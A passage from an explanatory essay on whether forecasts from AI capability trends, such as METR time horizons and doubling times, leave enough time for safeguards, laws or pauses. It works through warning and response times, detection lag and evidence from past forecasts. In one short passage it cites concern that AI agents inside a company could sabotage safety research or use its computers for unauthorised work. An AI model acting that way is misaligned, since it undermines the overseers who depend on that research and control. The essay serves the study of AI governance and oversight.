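# Does Warning from AI Capability Trends Come Early Enough to Act On?

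## What trend-based warning is and when it comes in time

Trend-based warning means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a dangerous level of ability by measuring how fast AI models (the trained programs behind tools such as chatbots) have improved and projecting that trend forward. The warning comes in time only if it leaves people long enough to act. Suppose forecasters estimate that in nine months AI models will be able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help, but the measure that would protect those networks takes twelve months to prepare. Even if the forecast is correct and everyone concerned believes it, the protection will arrive three months late.

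### The timing condition

The target of such a forecast is a *capability threshold*, a level of AI ability at which a named danger becomes possible, such as unaided attacks on well-defended networks. Some thresholds are loose descriptions, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fairly exact one for the point at which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) do most of an AI company's internal research and engineering. A company has reached it when giving up the agents it uses for software research and development would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

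Forecasters also need a measure that rises steadily enough to extrapolate. One such measure is an AI model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a working day. The *doubling time* is how long a measure takes to double, which for time horizons is now a matter of months. If the best model has a time horizon of eight hours, the threshold is 64 hours and the doubling time is three months, then the best model is three doublings, or nine months, from the threshold. Somebody has to establish the threshold separately, because the trend doesn't show where danger begins.

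*Warning time* is the time between a credible forecast that models will cross a threshold and the crossing itself. *Response time* runs from a credible warning until a protective measure works. The difference between them is the *margin*:

margin = warning time − response time

A response comes in time if the warning time is at least as long as the response time, that is, if the margin is zero or more. In the network example, the margin is 9 − 12 = −3 months, so the response comes three months late.

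The nine months are an estimate, which could be too high or too low. *Realised warning time* is the warning time people actually had, measured afterwards. It is negative if the warning came after the crossing. If the doubling time drops from three months to two the day after the forecast, the three doublings take six months, and the margin is −6 months rather than −3. *Recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, could cause such a drop.

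### What goes into the response time

Response time is the time it takes to notice the warning, decide what to do, build the measure and put it into force. In the network example, suppose these steps take one, three, six and two months.

Whether anyone notices a warning in time depends on how often they check. A nine-month warning that appears just after one yearly review runs out before the next. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, including time horizons.

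Models can also cross the threshold without anyone knowing. The *detection lag* is the time between a model reaching a capability and an observer establishing that it has, and it differs between observers. Clymer and colleagues think the growing automation of AI research is unlikely to surprise AI companies, but they are less confident about governments. When they wrote in April 2025, the American and British government institutes that test AI models did so only before a public release, and had no mechanism for tracking models that companies were using internally.

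Deciding takes time even when nobody disputes the forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers have historically made little use of forecasts, partly because an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given action would change that chance. They propose tying forecasts to particular choices and agreeing beforehand on observable signs that should prompt a rethink. One such sign would be AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and another would be the automation of more than half of AI research. Such signs help officials notice sooner that their plans need review, but most of the deciding still has to happen after that because the signs don't trigger a fixed response.

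Building a measure means designing and testing it, and putting it into force means taking all the remaining steps before it works. For example, a finished software patch doesn't protect a network until the network's operators install it.

The four parts take twelve months in total only if each starts after the previous one ends. If engineers start building as soon as they notice the warning, while their managers are still deliberating, the three months of deciding overlap with the six months of building. The total then falls from twelve months to nine, and the margin rises to zero. However, up to three months of engineering may be wasted if the managers reject the work. When protection requires several measures together, it isn't in place until the slowest one is finished.

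Estimates of how long real measures take often rest on little evidence. Clymer and colleagues write that "most safety practices require over two years of preparation" and treat the capability threshold as the natural deadline for having them ready. With a nine-month warning, two years of preparation would mean a margin of −15 months. But they don't break the figure down by practice or explain how they derived it. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the figure is best read as an informed judgement that serious measures take years, which could be well off for any particular measure.

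### What a positive or negative margin leaves open

It is tempting to read a negative margin as a prediction of disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show formally why that does not follow. They compare the typical interval between consequential changes to AI systems in use with the time needed to assess those changes and respond adequately. A company that makes such a change every three months and needs twelve to adapt its safeguards satisfies their inequality:

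interval between changes < response time

This interval measures how often change arrives, whereas warning time measures how far ahead people see a particular change coming. The same reasoning still applies to warning time. Safeguards do not necessarily fail when the response is slower than the change, because existing restrictions may already cover the change and developers can postpone deployment until an adequate response is ready.

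In the network example, the new skill may make little difference between month nine and month twelve if the developer already prevents its model from connecting to outside machines. Or the developer can wait to release the model until month twelve, when the protection is in place.

But postponement binds only the developer that postpones. A rival may release an equally capable model in month ten, or thieves may copy the first one. Clymer and colleagues also worry about risks that don't depend on release, such as AI agents inside the company sabotaging safety research or using its computers for unauthorised work. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are the hardest case, because no developer can recall them after release. So a negative margin is harmless if existing restrictions hold or if everyone who has the capability waits, but the second condition is hard to meet.

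A positive margin is not conclusive either, because a measure can be ready on time and still not work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable and that tests before release often fail to predict how models behave in use. The forecasters may also have set the threshold too high, in which case the danger starts earlier than planned. Models also keep improving after they cross the threshold. If the time horizon doubles every three months, a safeguard designed for models with a 64-hour horizon will have to handle models with a 128-hour horizon three months later.

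Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point with what they call the capability–control gap:

G = C(AI) − C(control)

Here C(AI) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems, and C(control) for the combined capacity of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap G widens. A widening gap may stay within what the safeguards can handle for some time, a constant gap may already be unsafe, and a narrowing gap may still be too wide. Nobody has a common scale for capability and control, so Sienicki and Sienicki treat G as conceptual shorthand and don't assign it numbers.

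The timing condition avoids this difficulty because both of its sides are in months, but it doesn't account for how good the measure is. A negative margin identifies a period, here from month nine to month twelve, when safety depends on something other than the planned measure. Anyone who accepts a negative margin ought to be able to say what safety depends on during that period.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

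The difficulty of recognizing a technology's harms in time to act is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, changing the technology is slow and expensive. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes a short statement of the first point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

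Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the two conditions behind the argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it to prevent them. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have predicted how much air pollution would follow. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but changing the car also meant changing the other technologies that had developed around it. AI may be becoming hard to change in the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe a small number of models that support applications in healthcare, finance and education, where fixing a model after deployment disrupts the services that rely on it.

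Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and instead favored decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and at little expense. In the terms used above, he gave up on lengthening the warning time and focused on shortening the response time. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), find that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. His remedies include keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to depend on one, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

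Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that without some prediction of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, nobody can tell how much to spend on it. Croy instead treats prediction as a matter of degree. People could foresee very little about the car in 1908, but by 1990 they could use its history to foresee a good deal about the electric car.

This view seems better for AI, up to a point. Capability trends are a partial prediction of the kind Croy means. Sarma and colleagues hold that some inputs to AI forecasts, such as the growth of computing power, have real predictive value, but they stress that forecasters have few resolved forecasts to check their methods against. However, Collingridge said people could not foresee a technology's social harm, and a capability trend predicts ability. A forecaster may know to within a few months when models will manage 64-hour tasks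 but have only a rough idea of what attackers will do with those models. The capability threshold is supposed to link ability to harm, which makes it the least reliable part of the forecast.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or even harmful, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their models that outsiders do not, both of which delay recognition of a risk. Competition between companies and poor coordination between institutions worsen the problem even when evidence is available, mostly by delaying the steps that follow recognition. In July 2026, the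 *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

The evidence dilemma adds a downside to acting early, which the timing condition leaves out. It also shows that warning time is partly a matter of choice. Suppose forecasters had published a rougher estimate six months sooner, when the crossing was fifteen months off, and officials had set it aside as too uncertain. With a lower standard of proof, officials would have had fifteen months of warning and a margin of +3, but a greater risk of spending a year preparing for the wrong thing. When officials decide how much evidence makes a forecast "credible," they are therefore choosing whether to risk preparing too late or preparing unnecessarily, even if they don't think of it that way.

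### Safeguards, laws and pauses

The balance between those risks depends on the response. AI companies build *safeguards* by training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse and protecting the model's files from theft. Governments pass *laws*, which can bind companies that would not act on their own, though major legislation typically takes years. A *pause* stops or slows the development or release of more capable models. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, until its safeguards meet a specified standard.

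Unlike safeguards and most laws, a pause can delay the crossing itself. If every developer able to reach the network-attack threshold stopped improving its models in month three and resumed in month nine, the crossing would move from month nine to month fifteen, three months after the twelve-month protective measure was ready. But a pause has a response time too. Here, the developers would have to notice the warning, agree to stop and find a way to check on one another within the first three months.

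## Calculating the warning time from a trend

The three doublings between a time horizon of eight hours and a threshold of 64 are easy to count. Real figures seldom lie a whole number of doublings apart, so the general calculation uses a logarithm:

warning time = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level)

The base-2 logarithm, log2, is the number of times the present level has to double to reach the threshold. Here 64 ÷ 8 = 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, so log2(8) is 3. To use the formula, a forecaster chooses a measure, sets a threshold on its scale, fits a trend to the results of past models and extrapolates it to the threshold. Every step involves judgement, and some choices change the answer by most of a year.

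### Choosing a measure and a threshold

The measure has to be able to keep doubling, which rules out a percentage score on a fixed test because it stops at 100. Time horizons have no such ceiling as long as someone keeps writing longer tasks, and they are measured in hours, which makes a threshold easy to picture.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in March 2025 at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mainly in software and research engineering, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models tend to succeed on tasks that take people a minute and fail on very long ones. METR fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model from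 the AI company Anthropic, had a time horizon of about an hour.

METR's newest time-horizon estimates are much higher. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and models do less well on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

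The threshold has to be on the same scale, so here it is a number of hours. One working month (167 hours) and one working year (2,000 hours) are convenient examples, not known danger levels.

### Fitting the trend

METR plots the time horizon of each leading model against its release date, on an axis where each step up multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025, METR fitted the line to models released since 2019 and found a doubling time of about seven months.

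By January 2026, METR had enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time depended heavily on the trend's starting year. It was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024.

The choice of tasks also affected the estimated doubling time, which for models since 2023 was 165 days with the older collection and 131 with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for its much later GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. November's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between January's 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR had changed its tasks again by November, so the rise from 89 to 110 days is weak evidence that progress slowed.

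Drawing a line through only two results is riskier still. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An increase from 12 hours to 27 in the eight and a half months before METR's November report would mean a doubling time of about seven months, twice what METR found. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the low end of the interval, the doubling time would be 3.6 months.

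The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

A straight line also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the one before. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

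The best models passed through that easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore be a one-time gain, and a trend that includes those years could underestimate the warning time. Today's models have time horizons far above 30 minutes, a range where Fithian's results fit the straight line better, but nobody has tested whether the line holds up to 2,000 hours.

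### Extrapolating to the threshold

One working month is a little over six times the present 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings, which take about 9.5 months at 3.6 months each. One working year is 74 times the present level, or 6.2 doublings, which take about 22 months. Counting from METR's report of 20 November 2026, models would reach the working month around the start of September 2027 and the working year around the start of October 2028.

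At the older seven-month doubling time, the same thresholds would be 18 and 43 months away. Every row of the table starts from 27 hours, and only the trend differs.

| Date of estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Warning time, one working month | Warning time, one working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 11 months | 27 months |
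| January 2026 | since 2024 | 2.9 months | 7.7 months | 18 months |
| November 2026 | latest METR trend | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |

The two middle rows come from the same tests, published on the same day. Two forecasters using the same data can still differ by more than eight months in their estimates for the working year because one starts the trend line in 2023 and the other in 2024. A longer period averages out chance differences between individual models, but it includes years when companies trained models differently. Recent trends seem safer for planning, since a forecaster who wrongly trusts the seven-month figure would tell officials they have almost twice as much time as they do.

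The formula can also estimate what level a capability will reach by a given date. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra reasoned that slightly fewer than two doublings a year would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up recently, Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40. Even this soon looked too low. The gap between 15 and 40 hours is 1.4 doublings, or only about five months of progress at the November pace.

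The 27-hour figure is for public models, and companies use stronger models internally before releasing them. If a company's internal models are three months ahead, a capability that the public trend places 9.5 months away will exist inside the company in 6.5 months. Forecasters can use the public trend for dangers that begin with release, such as misuse by customers. If a danger begins with internal use, they have to subtract the company's lead, which outsiders often don't know.

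### Which inputs matter most

Warning time shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. If the doubling time halves, so does the warning for every threshold, near or far.

The threshold matters much less, because doubling it adds only one doubling time to the warning. Raising it from one working year to two lengthens the warning from 22 months to 26. Even a twelvefold increase, from a working month to a working year, adds only 13 months. So even if a danger begins at a much higher capability level than some people fear, the extra warning may be short.

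Errors in the present level work in the same way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low.

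A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months at the present pace. The warning for the working month could then be from about 5 to 14 months, a wider range than January's two recent trends give. For the working year, this factor and the doubling time add about the same uncertainty, and for anything more distant the doubling time matters more. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time as well.

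Some critics think the present level is much lower for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A present level 33 times lower would add five doublings to the warning time, or 18 months at the current pace, and Naam argues that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly. How far this correction applies depends on the danger. Someone breaking into a network quickly learns whether an attempt has worked, so that work may be closer to METR's checkable tasks than to a researcher's normal week.

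### When each doubling is faster than the last

Suppose each doubling takes 15 percent less time than the one before, rather than the same time. If the first takes 3.6 months, the next five take 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9 and 1.6 months. The trend then reaches a working year, 6.2 doublings away, in 15 months instead of 22. It reaches a working month in 8.3 months instead of 9.5, a smaller loss of warning time because the acceleration has less time to build up.

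If r is the length of each doubling as a fraction of the one before, and n is the number of doublings to the threshold, then

warning time = first doubling time × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

With r = 0.85, the answer can never exceed 3.6 ÷ 0.15 = 24 months, however high the threshold. Taken literally, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within two years. Something would have to stop the doubling times from shrinking before then, but the formula can still be a fair approximation for the first several doublings. Over that range, raising the threshold adds even less time than before. Raising it from one working year to two adds only 1.3 months.

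A forecaster would have trouble noticing this acceleration early on. METR's 131-day estimate had a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, roughly 20 percent either way, so a single 15 percent drop in doubling time could easily be mistaken for noise. After three doublings, someone who still assumed 3.6 months per doubling would expect to reach the working-year threshold in another 11.6 months, when it would be only six months away.

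Progress can also jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that brought more than eight months' worth of progress at the earlier pace in two months. A jump of that size shortens the warning for every threshold by about six months. The essay considers whether Anthropic had trained the model with more computing power than the trend would predict. If so, the pace may fall back afterwards, but that would not restore the lost warning time.

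### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

There is some evidence that doubling times are already shrinking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that other skills may not have sped up as much.

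For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal benchmark results, computing data and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

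The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier growth was comparatively slow, which makes its recent speedup look larger.

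Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid revealing information that could speed up competitors. The published index makes some acceleration likely, but readers largely have to rely on METR's judgement for the overall verdict of "twice as fast".

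We can use that finding in the formula if we assume that a given gain on the index always corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. Under that assumption, the doubling time halves when the index rises twice as fast.

| Speed compared with the November trend | Doubling time | Warning time, one working month | Warning time, one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
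| 1.3 times | 2.8 months | 7.3 months | 17 months |
| 2 times | 1.8 months | 4.7 months | 11 months |
| 3 times | 1.2 months | 3.2 months | 7.5 months |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic. METR compared Anthropic's pace with that of 2024 and most of 2025, but the November trend includes public models from 2026. The 3.6 months may therefore already reflect some of the acceleration, so multiplying by the full factor would count that part twice.

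METR's time horizons for public models also haven't shown any clear halving of the doubling time. The explanation Mowshowitz (2026) offers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* is that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, at Mythos, with no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when the company's unreleased models are included. If so, the row for twice the speed deserves more weight for dangers that arise inside Anthropic than for those that depend on public models.

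Google came to a different conclusion about its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88 percent of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, however, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

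If the October finding holds for the whole field, the doubling time stays at 3.6 months and the warnings stay at 9.5 and 22 months. But both companies' results could be correct, since they describe different laboratories. The warning ends when the first developer crosses the threshold, so steady progress at Google gives nobody more time if Anthropic crosses it first. Google's finding still weakens the assumption that doubling times must shrink once AI writes most of a company's code.

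Whether doubling times keep shrinking depends on the cause. A one-time improvement leaves a shorter but constant doubling time, but if better models keep speeding up the work on their successors, each doubling could be faster than the last. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, although it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and it ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models.

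*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks that feedback loop into stages. More capable models do more research work, that work has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce still more capable models. The loop could fail at the middle stage if researchers, human or AI, lack the computing power to run their experiments. Davidson argues that Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest versions of this objection, because growth in AI labour sped up while growth in computing power did not. A shortage could still slow the loop later, and Davidson thinks the question "could go either way."

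Whether the trend speeds up once or keeps accelerating affects the warning time less than one might expect. If the doubling time falls once, from 3.6 months to 1.8, and stays there, the trend reaches the working-year threshold in 11 months. If the doubling time starts at 3.6 months and shrinks by 15 percent with each doubling, it takes 15 months. The gradual acceleration reaches the threshold sooner than the single halving only for thresholds above about 30 working years. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without a self-reinforcing loop, and that alone would cut the warning time by half or more.

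The formula is least useful when models are already close to the threshold. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the report's private version. That is only 0.02 of a doubling below a threshold of 2, so a measurement error of 2 percent could mean that the threshold has already been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

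## How much warning forecasts and tests have given so far

Nobody can check the forecasts in the previous section until at least 2027, but many older ones have come due. From those we can calculate how much warning people actually had:

realised warning time = date of crossing − date of a credible forecast

A forecast is credible if people had reason to believe it when it came out, which can be hard to determine. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and named Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". People had 14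 months of warning only if they believed Schmidt rather than Marcus.

A credible forecast can also predict too late a date, so that its readers get some warning but plan for more time than they have. For each forecast, the table therefore compares the predicted time until the crossing with the actual time.

| Milestone and forecaster | Forecast made | Date predicted | Date reached | Warning promised | Warning realised |
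|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major open maths problem (survey of AI researchers) | December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 | 29 years | 21 months |
| Matching top virologists on a test (biosecurity experts) | some months before April 2025 | after 2030 | by April 2025 | over 5 years | a few months |
| 32% on FrontierMath (Todd) | August 2025 | end of 2026 | by end of 2025 | 16 months | at most 4 months |
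| 24-hour time horizon (Cotra) | January 2026 | end of 2026 | February to November 2026 | 11.5 months | a few weeks to 10 months |

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard maths problems with checkable answers. If a team had relied on Todd's forecast and scheduled a twelve-month response to be ready at the end of 2026, it would have started at the end of 2025. Models had already passed the forecast score by then, so the response would have been at least a year late.

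The virology row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers then tested whether AI had reached it because the experts considered the result so important. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025.

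The experts had answered some months earlier, so their realised warning time was short but positive. It was negative for anyone who first heard of the danger from the published study. However, these warning times are measured against the date of a test result. Troubleshooting questions don't show whether a novice with an AI model could do the laboratory work, so the danger itself may have come later or may not have arrived yet.

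The range in the last row is wide because nobody knows when the crossing happened. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and writes the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), made the forecast on 14 January. It looked too low by February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a confidence interval that already included 24 hours. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

That correction may have gone too far. METR's November estimate for the best public models, up to 27 hours, is close to Cotra's original 24 hours and far below 100 hours. METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the January forecast now looks better than it did in March.

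Most of Cotra's other January forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten of them as of 13 August. AI had solved the hardest problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad and beaten a Pokémon game, but it was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. At that rate, a milestone forecast to take twelve months takes eight or nine. Cotra notes that the ten tasks were partly chosen for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

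### Trends against judgement

The forecasts in the first two rows, which were based on judgement, missed by about 27 years and by more than five years. Todd's and Cotra's, which started from trends, missed by about a year or less. The comparison is a little unfair because the experts were forecasting further ahead, which is harder with any method.

A panel that includes Todd allows a fairer comparison, because everyone on it answered the same question. They forecast the time horizon at 80 percent success, a stricter version of METR's usual measure. Most participants expected three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Todd predicted six hours, which still looked on track in October.

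Todd's own misses also support forecasting from the trend. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older pace, so Todd often chose a number halfway between. The faster trend continued. Todd also misread low scores. When a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but it is easy to dismiss as a gain of only two points. Todd corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

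Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. They may have had an advantage because they can see models that nobody outside their companies has used. Events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025.

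Expert judgement has predicted AI progress well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results for that year. The forecasters expected a top score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. On a test of simple computer tasks their forecast was somewhat low, at 60 percent compared with an actual score of 72.6. They were furthest off on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where their forecast was 20 points too low. So a group can forecast most benchmarks a year ahead accurately enough for most purposes, but in this case it was least accurate on hacking, the skill with the most obvious potential for harm.

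On the evidence so far, planners should start from the recent trend and expect it to be somewhat slow. That advice applies only to capabilities. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) notes that the people who did well by taking trend lines seriously have a worse record on politics and culture. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, the technical predictions mostly held up but the political ones mostly didn't. This matters for the margin because the time needed for a law or an international agreement depends on politics, so forecasters may know the warning time fairly well and still be badly wrong about the response time.

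### Detection lag

Each crossing date above is the date by which someone had established that the crossing had happened. The models may have had the ability earlier, and this detection lag makes the warning time look longer than it was. If testers notice a crossing three months late, an apparent four months of warning was only one month.

One cause is a shortage of hard tasks. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything on them. When a model solves every task, testers can't tell from its score whether it is slightly better than the test requires or far better.

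Testing also takes time. METR's examination of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, and at the November doubling time, the best models' time horizons grow by about 60 percent in that period. Outside testers also have to wait for access to a model that its developer may already be using internally.

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how a limited budget adds to the lag. The simulation runs from 2025 to 2030 in three-month steps, and the models' time horizon doubles about every seven months, as in METR's original trend. Bova estimated from METR's data that the cost of running a task about doubles when the time it takes a person doubles. An ideal test would include tasks ranging from those the current model solves 90 percent of the time to those it solves 10 percent. Testers who can't afford them all drop the hardest, most expensive ones first.

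Bova then compared two ways of deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold of about 291 hours of human work. The first was METR's method, which fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The second imitated common practice by adding up the share of tasks solved at each level of difficulty, with more weight on harder levels.

METR's method detected the crossing at about the right time even on a small budget. The weighted score did so only when testers could afford nearly the full test. With less money, testers detected the crossing later and were increasingly likely not to detect it before 2030, because the hardest tasks carry the most weight. Without those tasks, even a model that solves every remaining one may score below the threshold.

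The result is a good argument against relying on simple scores, but it probably makes METR's method look better than it is. Bova's simulated models succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that METR's method fits. The simulation also fixes the curve's slope, while slopes in the real data varied a good deal. Real estimates become much less certain when a test runs out of hard tasks, as METR's did for Claude Opus 4.6, so a fitted curve can make up for only some of the missing hard tasks.

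### The UK network tests, April to December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran into each of these problems within one year. It uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and take over.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. For a threshold eight times the current level, which is three doublings away, that reduces the warning time from 24 months to about 14, although only three months had passed. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin.

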